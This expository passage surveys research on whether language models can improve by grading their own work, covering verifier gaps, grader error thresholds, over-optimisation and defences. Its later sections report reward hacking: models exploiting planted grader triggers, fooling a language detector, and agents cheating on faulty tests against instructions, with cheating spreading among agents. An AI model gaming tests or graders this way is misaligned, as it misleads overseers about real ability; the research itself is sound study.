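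Computation could also run short. A laboratory with a fixed number of chips can run only so many experiments at once, and training each new generation of models may take months. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) acknowledges both obstacles but argues that better algorithms could overcome them. It estimates that the efficiency of training language models doubles about every six months. At that rate, a model that takes four months to train today could be matched a year from now with one month of training on the same chips. Progress would accelerate if these gains outpaced the growing effort needed to find the next ones, and Forethought thinks they probably do. But the estimates come from years in which laboratories were also adding chips and running larger experiments, so they are weaker evidence about what human or AI researchers could discover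 with a fixed supply.

Sutton and Javed point to another limit, which is that today's models don't learn on the job. An assistant can store notes about its user, but as Sutton says of today's language models, "Their weights never change" while people are using them. This is a severe handicap under the big world hypothesis, which holds that no amount of preparation can cover every situation, so an agent has to adapt to the part of the world it is in. Better grading during training wouldn't remove the handicap, because a model that graded its work perfectly in training could still fail to learn once it was in use. Sutton proposes an agent that sets itself smaller problems, as a baby does with toys, and learns from them continually. He admitted in his MIT lecture that this doesn't work yet. Conventional neural networks that keep learning can forget old skills or lose the ability to acquire new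 ones, so he had no large-scale examples to show.

### Where the four views differ

None of these critics denies that a model can learn from proofs a checker has accepted, so success in formal mathematics does little to decide between their views. A closed loop that kept improving for many rounds would count against the first two. If the third is right, laboratories will find better graders, but something else will limit progress.

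| View | Do gains saturate? | Is an outside signal necessary? | Do gains spread beyond checkable work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable self-grading sustains improvement | Not while grading stays accurate and new problems keep coming | Strong version: no. Moderate version: yes, but automatic checks are enough | Strong version: yes, to anything the model can judge. Moderate version: as new checks appear, or through better AI research |
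| Closed loops run dry | Yes, once the model has made use of the information it already has | Yes, though rules and proof checkers count | Only where data, experiments or other independent tests can correct the model |
| The world must do the grading | Yes for models that depend on human data and judgement, but not for agents that keep learning from experience | Yes, from the consequences of actions | Yes, to any work with measurable consequences |
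| Grading is not the scarce input | They slow down or stay roughly linear unless the real shortage eases | Usually, but more of it wouldn't remove the main limit | Not automatically, since choosing goals and learning on the job are separate skills |

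## How much easier is checking than producing?

Everyone who expects self-grading to sustain improvement assumes that checking an answer is easier than producing one. Wei's Sudoku example makes this look obvious. Computer scientists make the idea more precise by defining two classes of problems. NP contains, roughly, the problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, meaning in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. P contains the problems it can also solve quickly. Most researchers believe, though nobody has proved, that some problems in NP are not in P, which would make them easy to check but hard to solve. Sudoku extended to grids of any size is among the hardest problems in NP, so it has this property if any problem does.

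### When checking is harder

NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so it doesn't show how common such problems are. Outside NP, checking can be harder than producing. Anyone can write a program that halts, such as one that prints a word and stops, but no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program will halt. Similarly, a computer can multiply two 500-digit primes in a fraction of a second, but there is no known practical way to confirm from the product alone that it has exactly two prime factors.

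In the example with primes, the producer knows the two primes and the checker doesn't, so the checker can ask for them. The checker then only has to multiply them and run a quick primality test on each. A programmer can likewise supply a proof that a program halts, and a checker who can't follow the proof can send the program back. The checker doesn't need a method that works for every possible case. Similarly, someone who wants a pile of sand more than six inches tall would need precise instruments to judge a pile of 6.0000001 inches, but could ask for a taller one.

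Sending work back helps only if the checker notices a problem. This is difficult in software security, where a checker must rule out every possible attack to certify that a program is secure, while a dishonest programmer needs to hide only one flaw. Defenders of the assumption reply that a specific flaw is easy to confirm, because whoever finds it can demonstrate the attack. A second AI system could therefore search for flaws and report them. In contests where programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, outsiders can often recognise the trick fairly quickly once someone points it out. But a search that finds nothing doesn't prove that the program is safe, and nobody would have a record of flaws too subtle to recognise.

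Checking becomes hard when someone may be choosing answers to fool the checker. Training a model can have the same effect without any intent to deceive, because it makes whatever the grader accepts more common, including wrong answers. Over many rounds, the model therefore tends to produce more of the mistakes the grader misses. A program that applies the rules of Sudoku misses none, but a judge reading an argument can miss a mistake because it is persuasive.

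### Measuring the gap

For training, the useful question is how much a particular grader improves a particular model's answers. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned this into a quantity that researchers can measure. Let *J*(*f*) be the average score of the answers from generator *f*. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, this is simply the generator's accuracy. A grader *g* then gives each answer a weight, and the weights make some answers to a problem more common and others rarer. Writing *f*[*w*(*g*)] for the reweighted answers, the generator–verifier gap is

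gap(*f*, *g*) = *J*(*f*[*w*(*g*)]) − *J*(*f*)

In the simplest case, the grader gives a weight of 1 to the answers it accepts and 0 to those it rejects. The gap is the accuracy of accepted answers minus the accuracy of all answers. In self-grading, *f* and *g* are the same model.

Suppose a model answers one problem 100 times and gets 40 answers right. Its grader accepts 80% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones, which leaves 32 right answers and 18 wrong ones. Of those 50, 64% are right, compared with 40% of the original 100, so the gap is 24 percentage points.

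A gap of 24 points would be impossible for a model that was already 99% accurate, so Song and colleagues also define a *relative gap*, which divides the gain by the room for improvement:

relative gap = (filtered accuracy − original accuracy) / (1 − original accuracy)

Here the ratio is 0.24 / 0.60 = 0.40, so the filter removed 40% of the error. The researchers calculate this ratio for each problem and then average the results.

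If the model is right with probability *p*, and the grader accepts right answers with probability *a* and wrong ones with probability *b*, the gap on a single problem is

gap = *p*(1 − *p*)(*a* − *b*) / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

This formula contains two of the three conditions that Song and colleagues give for improvement. The answers to a problem must vary in quality, because the gap is zero when *p* is 0 or 1. The grader's verdicts must also be informative, because the gap is zero when *a* equals *b*. If the grader accepts wrong answers more often than right ones, filtering makes the model worse. The third condition is that training must make the model's answers resemble the filtered set.

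Average accuracy doesn't show whether the first condition holds. A model that always solves 40 of 100 problems and never solves the other 60 also has 40% accuracy, but no grader can improve its answers by choosing among them.

The formula also shows how much rejecting doubtful answers can help. If 40% of the model's answers were right, a grader that accepted only 20% of right answers and 1% of wrong ones would raise accuracy to 93% among the accepted answers. But the model would have to produce many more answers to get the same number accepted, and the grader might reject right answers because they were unfamiliar.

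Suppose training works perfectly, so the model from the first example gives right answers 64% of the time, and the grader keeps the same error rates. Out of the next 100 answers, the grader accepts about 51 right ones and 11 wrong ones, and training on these raises accuracy to about 83%. A third round would raise it to 93%. Each round multiplies the odds of a right answer by 80/30, so even this mediocre grader would eventually bring the model's accuracy close to 100%.

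A real grader's error rates change after the first round, because the wrong answers that survive are the ones it mistakenly accepted. If a grader always gives the same verdict on the same answer, then after one round the model produces only answers that this grader accepts. In the second round the grader accepts all of them, and accuracy stays at 64%.

A language model's verdicts on the same answer vary, but often only slightly. When Song and colleagues had a 72-billion-parameter model grade each answer 64 times, its verdicts on most answers were almost always the same. They also tried knockout tournaments, in which the model compared answers in pairs and the winners advanced. Each round generally improved accuracy less than the one before, because the wrong answers that survived were the ones the model was more likely to misjudge.

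### Which models and tasks have a gap

Song and colleagues measured the gap in several families of openly available models, with up to 72 billion parameters. They used models that had only been pretrained, so that later training would not affect the results. Each model wrote 128 answers to every problem and graded each answer once. One family, Qwen-1.5, was tested on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and wrote a short justification before accepting or rejecting each answer. The results were as follows:

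| Parameters (billions) | Accuracy | Gap (points) | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11.3% | 0.0 | 0.0% |
| 1.8 | 32.8% | 1.6 | 4.5% |
| 4 | 50.2% | 2.4 | 8.2% |
| 7 | 53.2% | 4.1 | 14.1% |
| 14 | 63.9% | 1.8 | 7.8% |
| 32 | 70.3% | 3.1 | 15.3% |
| 72 | 74.6% | 3.6 | 21.8% |

With suitable grading methods, the relative gap tends to grow with pretraining compute. The researchers conjecture that every tenfold increase in compute adds about the same amount to the relative gap, although the 14-billion-parameter model in the table breaks the pattern. The gap in points shows no such trend. Larger models removed a larger share of their errors partly because they had fewer errors left, so these results don't suggest that a stronger model will gain more accuracy from each round. All the gaps in points are far smaller than the 24 points in the worked example.

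The smallest models gained almost nothing from this kind of grading. Song and colleagues conclude that a model needs some minimum ability to follow instructions and reason before it can improve itself. But the results also depend heavily on how the grader gives its verdict. In another method, the model labelled each answer "Correct" or "Incorrect" without any reasoning, and the researchers kept the 20% of answers with the highest probability of "Correct". With this method, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen-1.5 model gained 7.4 points, but the 14-billion-parameter one lost 5.6. A Qwen-2 model with only half a billion parameters gained 3.4 points.

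Different checking methods make partly different mistakes, so combining them can help. For a Qwen-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters, filtering answers by the probability of "Correct" gave a gap of 5.3 points, and filtering by scores out of ten gave 2.8. Keeping only the answers that passed both filters gave 7.7.

On trivia questions, the gap almost disappeared. The largest Qwen-2 model answered 41% correctly, and grading its own answers changed that score by less than a third of a percentage point. No model in that family gained a full point. Song and colleagues suggest that a model that never learned a fact can neither produce nor recognise it, though *The Future of Facts* (2026) disputes that their result rules out a gap for facts in general.

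More surprisingly, only a few of the largest models gained substantially from filtering on Sudoku, even though the puzzles had only four rows and four columns. Checking a solution means looking for repeated numbers in four rows, four columns and four 2-by-2 blocks. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model solved 8.8% of the puzzles, and filtering raised this to 25.8%, but the 7-billion-parameter version gained nothing. The smaller models apparently couldn't do even these simple checks reliably. So a problem that is easy to check in theory can still be hard for a particular model to check, and a short program would have graded the solutions better than any of the models.

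Song and colleagues also let one model grade another. The gap grew when they paired the same generator with a more capable grader, and shrank when they paired the same grader with a more capable generator, because the generator's mistakes were then harder to spot. *Variation in Verification* (2025) similarly finds that, with GPT-4o as the grader, the gains were greatest for generators of weak to medium strength. When a model grades itself, greater capability therefore makes it a better grader but also makes its mistakes harder to catch.

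### Newer models have less to gain from checking themselves

The models in that experiment date from 2024 or earlier, before companies routinely trained models to reason at length. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models, including some trained in this way, on nine kinds of task. As in the worked example, they subtracted the accuracy of all answers from the accuracy of the accepted answers, but they did so across a whole set of problems. To test whether this difference predicts real gains, they let the generator in each of 144 generator-grader pairings try up to ten times, until the grader accepted an answer. The predicted and actual gains were closely related.

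The newer reasoning models, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, gained very little from grading their own answers, while older families such as Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 gained more. This seems to conflict with the growth that Song and colleagues saw, but reasoning models may already do much of the checking while they answer. Lu and colleagues searched the answers for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, against 1–2% for the older families. If this explanation is right, the reasoning models' answers already include much of the benefit of checking, so a separate round adds little.

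Another possible explanation is that models tend to accept wrong answers that resemble their own. When Lu and colleagues compared Qwen models before and after reasoning training, the trained models were more likely to accept their own wrong answers. Across models, graders also accepted more wrong answers when the generator's solutions resembled their own. Both explanations may be right. Phrases such as "let me check" don't show that any useful checking took place.

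Grading answers from another model family worked better, and training in reasoning increased those gains. A model's grading ability therefore seems to depend on whose answers it is grading. This is a bigger problem for the strong case for self-grading than for the moderate one, which relies on automatic checks.

The gains also varied by task, and were larger for mathematics, Sudoku and logic puzzles than for questions about science, social science and common knowledge. Lu and colleagues argue that checking an answer to a knowledge question takes much the same knowledge as answering it.

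More recent evidence from mathematics is more favourable. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well six models judge proofs written by language models for problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. Human experts had already graded the proofs. The models were scored on *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of correct proofs a model accepts and the share of flawed proofs it rejects. The grader in the worked example would score 75%.

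The weakest of the six, an open model with 35 billion parameters, scored 76.6%, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 87.7%. If Gemini made both kinds of error at the same rate, filtering with it would raise accuracy from 40% to about 83%. Naik and colleagues point out that large models lead small ones by much more at solving hard problems than they did at checking these proofs. So a model can apparently judge some proofs it could not have written. But this experiment did not test how well each model judged its own proofs.

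The mistakes show one way that being able to solve a problem can interfere with checking a solution. Sometimes a model repeated the proof's faulty reasoning and accepted it. Other times it noticed a missing step, filled it in, and passed the proof as if the step had been there. One remedy was to ask the model to write out its repairs, then reject the proof if they were substantial. Naik and colleagues had the model grade each proof 12 times, using several such instructions, and accepted proofs that passed at least eight times. On one set of proofs, this raised the 35-billion-parameter model's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2%, so some of its weakness had come from poor instructions.

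Checking can also require producing, because someone has to write the answer keys that Wei recommends. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) finds that models that judge a given answer well still leave out valid answers when they list the acceptable ones. If such a list is used for grading in training, it penalizes the correct answers it omits. The paper also cites a study in which the usual order of difficulty was reversed, and models were better at writing the rules that decide whether a program has passed a test than at telling which of those rules were correct.

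### Where training stops

A gap at the start may not last into the next round. Song and colleagues trained four Qwen-1.5 models on the answers each had generated and accepted, then repeated the process with the new models. On GSM8K the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for models with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters. On a harder set of mathematics problems this took about four rounds.

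After one round, the two smaller models gained more accuracy than the gap could explain, because they had learned to put their answers in the required format. That part of the early improvement did not come from better mathematics.

Training also reduced the variety of the answers. For the 7-billion-parameter model, pass@*k* rose for small *k* and fell for large *k*, so the model solved more problems on the first attempt but fewer when given many attempts. Song and colleagues think the grader was rejecting rare correct answers and letting the model settle on common wrong ones. When they graded with the official answers, pass@*k* at large *k* did not fall. Grading with the 72-billion-parameter model did not prevent the fall, so a better grader was not enough. However, their runs were short, and in the 15-round run by Wang and colleagues described earlier, the model lost variety even with official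 solutions.

Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, tried to predict where such training will end. They compare the model's ordinary answers with the ones it selects. To select an answer, the model writes several, discards those it rates poorly, and keeps the one it finds most probable, adjusted for length. Let *U*ₛ be the model's average uncertainty about its ordinary answers, measured as the negative logarithm of their probability, and let *U*ᵥ be the same for the selected answers. Lower values are better. The difference *G* = *U*ₛ − *U*ᵥ is the gap, and the model assumes that it drives all the improvement:

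d*U*ₛ/d*t* = −*α*(*kG* − *b*)

d*U*ᵥ/d*t* = −*β*(*kG* − *b*)

Here *t* is training time, *α* and *β* set how quickly the ordinary and selected answers improve, and *k* and *b* describe how strongly the gap pushes the model. Sun and colleagues assume that *α* is larger than *β*, so the ordinary answers catch up. The gap then shrinks exponentially from its starting value *G*₀ towards *L* = *b*/*k*:

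*G*(*t*) = *L* + (*G*₀ − *L*)e^(−*k*(*α* − *β*)*t*)

Training can therefore stop while the selected answers are still better than the ordinary ones, because *L* need not be zero. The total improvement in the ordinary answers is

*α*(*G*₀ − *L*) / (*α* − *β*)

For example, suppose the gap starts at 10 and ends at 2, and the selected answers improve half as fast as the ordinary ones. Then the selected answers improve by 8 and the ordinary ones by 16. If the selected answers didn't improve at all, the ordinary ones would gain only 8 before training stopped. A larger starting gap leads to a better result, and so does a grader that keeps improving.

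According to the same equations, self-sustaining improvement would require the grader to improve as fast as the generator. If *β* equalled *α*, the gap would never close and uncertainty would keep falling at a steady rate, though this couldn't continue forever because uncertainty measured this way can't fall below zero.

Sun and colleagues tested their theory on small models from the Phi and Llama families. Exponential curves closely fitted Phi-4-mini's uncertainty over ten rounds of training, and its accuracy on the competition mathematics problems it trained on rose from 30.3% to 45.1%. Developers could fit such a curve to the first few rounds to estimate whether more training is worth the cost.

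A good fit is only moderate evidence for the theory, because many processes that slow down look exponential. A model can also become more certain of wrong answers, which would count as progress by this measure. The equations allow improvement to level off but not reverse, whereas Wang and colleagues saw accuracy fall in longer runs.

Answers from a stronger model raised the limit in some cases. When Sun and colleagues replaced some of the selected answers with ones from DeepSeek-V3, accuracy on the competition problems rose by another 1.2 points for Phi-4-mini and 3.4 for a Llama model. On GSM8K, where the small models already did almost as well as DeepSeek-V3 after training themselves, the outside answers made little difference or slightly reduced accuracy. Adding the outside answers early, late or evenly throughout training gave similar results.

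Whether a grader can keep pace is partly a question of what training teaches. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, trained three Qwen2.5 models in two ways. One version earned rewards for solving mathematics problems, and the other for correctly judging its own solutions. The researchers then had all the models judge solutions by another model:

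| Parameters (billions) | Judging accuracy before training | After training to solve | After training to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Training to solve problems barely improved the smallest model's judgement and made the middle one's worse, but it improved the largest model's almost as much as direct training in judging did. Transfer in the other direction was stronger, as models trained only to judge solved about as many problems as those trained to solve. The largest model averaged 38.4% when trained to judge and 38.9% when trained to solve, and the version trained to judge needed only about a quarter as many tokens. Training a model to judge may therefore be a good way to improve its problem-solving too. But Chen and colleagues checked solutions against reference answers to decide which verdicts to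 reward, so the better judgement depended on ground truth from outside the loop.

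## How accurate must a grader be, and does it survive being trained against?

The second premise of the case for self-grading is that the grader stays reliable as the model improves, but graders make mistakes from the start. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of graders. In one study, a program that checked answers to competition mathematics problems against a key rejected 10.4% of the right answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model doing the same job rejected 16.2% of the right answers and accepted 33.6% of the wrong ones. The premise can still hold with errors of this size if training tolerates them and they don't grow once a model trains against the grader.

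### The threshold at zero

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how much error reinforcement learning can tolerate. As before, let *a* and *b* be the shares of right and wrong answers that the grader accepts. Their difference is

*J* = *a* − *b*

*J* is 1 for a perfect grader, 0 for a coin toss, and negative for a grader that accepts wrong answers more often than right ones. For the two mathematics graders above, it is about 0.90 and 0.50.

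Now let *w* be the share of the model's answers to a problem that are wrong. Under the group formula that DeepSeek used, and with many answers per group, *w* changes during training at the rate

d*w*/d*t* = −*η* (*J*/*σ*) [*w*(1 − *w*)]²

Here *η* is the size of the training steps and *σ* is the standard deviation of the grader's scores on the problem. Everything on the right-hand side except *J* is positive as long as the model gives both correct and wrong answers, so the sign of *J* determines how the share of wrong answers changes. If *J* is positive, wrong answers become rarer. If it is zero, the model drifts, and if it is negative, wrong answers take over.

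Grading errors slow learning but don't reverse it as long as *a* is larger than *b*, because the formula compares each answer with the rest of its group. A grader that accepts 30% of wrong answers rewards them, but this also raises the group's mean, which the formula subtracts from every score. On average, the subtraction leaves only the difference between the rewards for right and wrong answers. Single updates often favor wrong answers, but right answers gain over many updates.

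Rad and colleagues estimate that a *J* of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of training steps needed, but their equation implies a larger slowdown late in training. The share of wrong answers eventually falls in proportion to 1/*t*² with a perfect grader, but only 1/*t* with one that sometimes rejects right answers. Reducing that share a hundredfold therefore takes ten times as long in the first case and a hundred times as long in the second.

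To test the theory, they trained a model with 3 billion parameters on 10,239 Python problems and flipped the test results at random, at chosen rates. The model solved about 12.8% of a separate set of problems before training. After 1,410 steps it scored as follows:

| *J* | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 10% | 20% | 18.6% |
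| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 50% | 60% | 0.2% |

The direction of change matched the prediction in every row. The runs were too short to show whether the noisier graders would eventually have produced the same accuracy as the perfect one. In practice they may not, because many developers, including DeepSeek, penalise a model for drifting from an earlier copy of itself. Under the same theory, training then stops where the reward and the penalty balance, and a lower *J* moves that point towards worse answers.

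The two rows with a *J* of 0.3 also show that accepting wrong answers did more harm than rejecting right ones. The equation helps explain why. On a problem that the model solves 12.8% of the time, the strict grader accepts very few answers, so *σ* is small and *J*/*σ* is about 1.6. The lenient grader accepts most answers, right or wrong, so *σ* is larger and *J*/*σ* is about 0.7. Early progress should therefore be more than twice as fast with the strict grader.

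### A hard problem

As problems get harder, a larger share of the answers a lenient grader accepts are wrong. Suppose a model solves a problem 1% of the time and its grader, as in the earlier filtering example, accepts 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. Out of 10,000 answers, the grader accepts 80 of the 100 right ones and 2,970 of the 9,900 wrong ones. Only about 2.6% of the accepted answers are right, even though *J* is 0.5.

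Reinforcement learning can still make progress. In a large group, each accepted answer gets an advantage of +1.51 and each rejected answer gets −0.66. The grader accepts most right answers, so their advantage averages +1.08, while that of wrong answers averages −0.01. Training therefore favours right answers, even though they are a tiny minority of the answers it rewards.

But by the equation, progress is about nine times slower than with a perfect grader, and about 590 times slower than with the same grader on a problem that the model solves half the time. Real groups are also small. About 85% of groups of 16 would contain no right answer, so their updates could only favour some wrong answers over others. These updates tend to cancel out if the grader's errors are random, but they add up if it accepts the same wrong answers every time.

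Fine-tuning on accepted answers, as STaR does, fares worse because it uses no rejected answers for comparison. Here 97.4% of the accepted answers are wrong, so a model that imitated them perfectly would solve the problem 2.6% of the time. If the grader's error rates stayed fixed, the model would need five rounds of filtering and retraining to get past 50%. For half of the accepted answers to be right in the first round, a grader that accepts 80% of right answers could accept no more than 0.8% of wrong ones. A proof checker can meet that standard, but the language model that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers is far from it. The accuracy a grader needs therefore depends on how hard the problems are and how the developer uses its grades.

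### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

All of this assumes that the error rates stay fixed. When researchers flip verdicts at random, models often still learn well. Gupta and Joshi cite a 7-billion-parameter model whose score on competition mathematics rose from 4.8% to 72.0% even though researchers had reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions. It reached 75.9% with correct rewards. The theory has exceptions even when error rates are fixed, since a Llama model of similar size collapsed with 30% of rewards reversed, at a *J* of 0.4.

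Real graders make mistakes in patterns, and a model can learn these patterns. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) deliberately built such patterns into a grader. They trained two models to add and subtract decimal numbers. Training with a correct grader raises accuracy on this task from about 20% to about 90%. They then made the grader accept any answer that contained a certain word.

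When the grader rewarded the word "Certainly", the models learned to open with it. Every answer then earned full reward, so the models had nothing more to learn from the grader, and accuracy levelled off early. When the rewarded word was "python", the models learned to write what looked like a program followed by an invented output. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy in this case ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct grader.

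Egashira and colleagues traced the difference to how often the model produced the trigger before training and whether answers containing it tended to be right. Common triggers that appeared mostly in wrong answers led to collapse. Triggers that appeared mostly in right answers also spread, but did less damage. Rare triggers that appeared mostly in wrong answers disappeared before the model could exploit them.

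The grader's initial error rate poorly predicted how well training would work. Accuracy stalled when the grader accepted any answer close enough to the true sum. Accepting near misses on only one side of the true sum halved the range of accepted wrong answers, but the results were worse, apparently because the models learned to aim too high or too low.

Wrongly rejecting answers was much less harmful. When a grader rejected every answer in English, one model switched to Chinese, and the other learned to fool the language detector by adding repetitive English words. Both then learned arithmetic, but later than usual.

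Judges can have triggers that nobody planted. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge that tended to approve answers beginning with phrases that sounded like reasoning. After the model was trained against this judge, 94% of the model's outputs contained only the words "Thought Process:". With another judge, five of ten training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

A judge can also become less reliable without any such trick. Song and colleagues found that a stronger model's mistakes are harder to spot. In one comparison that Gupta and Joshi cite, a judge without an answer key went from catching 68% of wrong answers to catching 17% as the model writing them got stronger. It then accepted 83% of wrong answers, so it would have to accept more than 83% of right ones to keep *J* above zero. This comparison took place outside training, but the second premise has to rule out the same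 situation.

Another of the surveyed experiments gives a rough guide to how accurate a judge must be. Judges with at least 92% accuracy improved a model, while those with 81% or less left it worse than before training. An 81% accurate judge usually has a clearly positive *J*, so the fixed-rate theory would have predicted slow improvement.

### Leaky test suites

Errors in software tests fall between a planted trigger and random noise. A weak test suite accepts the same wrong program every time, but that program may be a genuine attempt at the task with a bug that no test covers. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) measured how such errors affect training and preregistered its main predictions.

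The experiment used 250 short Python tasks from the MBPP benchmark. One copy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model earned rewards for passing the original set of about three tests per task, while another earned them for passing a different set of about 105 tests per task. Everything else was the same, and Zhang ran both versions five times for 400 steps.

The model trained on the weak tests collected 8.37 percentage points more reward. On new tasks, where both models had to pass the stricter kind of test, it trailed by 0.20 points, and Zhang could rule out a gap of more than about 0.75. Both models improved. The extra reward had therefore inflated the training scores with little effect on ability.

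However, Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that had failed the extra tests and judged 47.57% of them wrong. The rest had failed because the extra tests were at fault, or for some other reason that didn't make the program wrong.

The model apparently never learned to exploit the leaks. The share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests was the same late in training as at the beginning, and untrained models already made most of the same mistakes. The share didn't grow in two other models trained for 800 steps either, though the evidence for one was too weak to rule out a moderate rise. A bug that the grader misses on one task doesn't help the model on the next, whereas opening with "Certainly" worked on every problem.

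Zhang's models had at most 1.5 billion parameters and wrote short functions. A stronger model with control over a whole software project has more ways to exploit a test. Gupta and Joshi cite an attacker program that was run on sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs. On 28.5% of those tasks, it found a wrong solution that passed the tests. Gupta and Joshi found no study that had yet trained a model on tasks of this kind and measured the effect of such grading errors.

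### When the score itself collapses

Training can also fail when nothing is obviously wrong with the grader. Lin (2026), in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on competitive programming, rewarding each program that passed its tests. The share that passed rose from 25% to 81% in about 50 steps, then fell almost to zero by step 200.

The fault lay with the training method, because the model's test score collapsed. If the model had learned to fool the tests, its score would have stayed high while its real ability fell. Lin attributes the collapse to updates that narrowed the model to a few brittle habits and overwrote its general knowledge of programming. The tests may have made this worse by rewarding some of those habits, but Lin did not examine that separately.

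Lin used the usual safeguard, penalising the model for moving away from a reference copy, but the model still collapsed in every stage of training. One problem was that each new stage used the damaged model from the previous stage as its reference.

Lin had used an older method, REINFORCE, which uses raw rewards without comparing answers within a group. Adding the comparison raised the average final score after ten short stages from 11.8% to 20.7%. But the score still fell about 17 points from its peak within a stage, much as before. Stopping each stage soon after the expected peak and starting the next from the best saved copy brought the older method's score to 22.2%. Combining both changes beat the group comparison alone in two of three runs, but in the third the score fell to zero in the last stage.

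The fall from 81% to nearly zero happened in a single run, though many others had smaller falls. The models that Rad and colleagues trained on Python problems kept improving for 1,410 steps whenever *J* was positive, so such a collapse isn't inevitable. Wang and colleagues graded against official solutions, but accuracy still fell in their 15-round run. A reliable grader at least lets developers see the collapse and return to an earlier copy of the model.

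### Over-optimisation

With a learned judge, the damage is harder to see because the score keeps rising. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this in 2022, using a fixed reward model in place of human evaluators. They trained other reward models, the proxies, to imitate its preferences, then optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked how the fixed model scored the answers. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) reports in its summary of the result that true quality at first rose with the square root of the language model's Kullback–Leibler divergence from its starting point, then stalled or declined. This divergence measures how much the probabilities of the model's answers have changed.

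Gao and colleagues did not find a simple rule for how the safe distance depends on the amount of data behind the proxy. Aouad and colleagues supply one. Suppose the proxy learned from *M* comparisons between pairs of answers, and the model may move a distance *K*. In their mathematical model, the gain in true quality is at most

*s* √(2 min{*K*, log(1 + 2*rM*)})

where *s* is the spread in quality among possible answers and *r* is the share of answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The logarithm comes from the nature of selection. *M* comparisons cover at most 2*M* different answers, and the best of a larger pool is only slightly better than the best of a smaller one.

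The smaller of the two terms sets the limit on the possible gain. Once *K* exceeds the logarithm, increasing *K* further doesn't raise that limit and risks exploiting the proxy's mistakes. With *r* set to 1, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the limit by less than 40%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the source of truth, up to 300,000 comparisons, and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The rule explained 97–99% of the variation in the gains. This is evidence against the plan of building a judge once and training against it indefinitely. The finding doesn't apply to a proof checker, which doesn't learn its standard from examples.

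### Cheating among agents

Frontier models in 2026 often work in teams and read one another's output. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six of these models. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade cheating to pass the test. An honest agent could report it or submit a correct program that failed it.

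When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of past submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced the increase to a sentence in the team instructions stating that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

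Cheats influenced other agents even when a reviewer caught them. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

Warnings from honest agents worked better. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated after seeing a single cheat, 12 cheated when a teammate had also posted a warning, and 2 cheated after a second warning. But when the record marked the cheat as accepted, 82% cheated despite a warning.

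The behaviour varied by model and situation. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on a second problem in the same conversation than agents that hadn't (70% against 32%). In the large networks, however, no agent cheated on the second problem. All the problems contained a deliberately faulty test, so the percentages don't show how common cheating is in ordinary work.

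These experiments didn't train any models, but they matter for self-improvement because developers may train the next model on work that the previous model's grader accepted. Gupta and Joshi describe a case in which researchers trained six models on worked solutions, 1.2% of which contained cheating. Two of the six began to cheat within 100 steps of later reinforcement learning, and their real performance collapsed. In 2026, some frontier agents have also looked for the criteria they would be graded on, which would let them optimize for the score directly.

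### Defences

One defence is to test the model on cases it couldn't have prepared for. In a set of logic puzzles, models had to find the rule behind some examples, but the checker tested only whether their answer fitted those examples, so the models learned to list the examples instead. According to Gupta and Joshi, a checker that also tried each answer on an equivalent puzzle with different labels kept the reward close to true performance throughout training. Hidden tests for software rely on the same idea, since a program that hard-codes answers to the visible cases will fail on new ones.

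Developers can also repair the tests and protect them from the model. In one study of agents that use software tools, stricter graders cut successful exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% of attempts without reducing honest success. Finding the weak tests can take little work. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the model before training, and the share that passed the weak tests but failed the strict ones closely predicted which tasks would later reward bad code during training. Repairing the worst 18 of the 250 sets of tests would have removed about half of those rewards.

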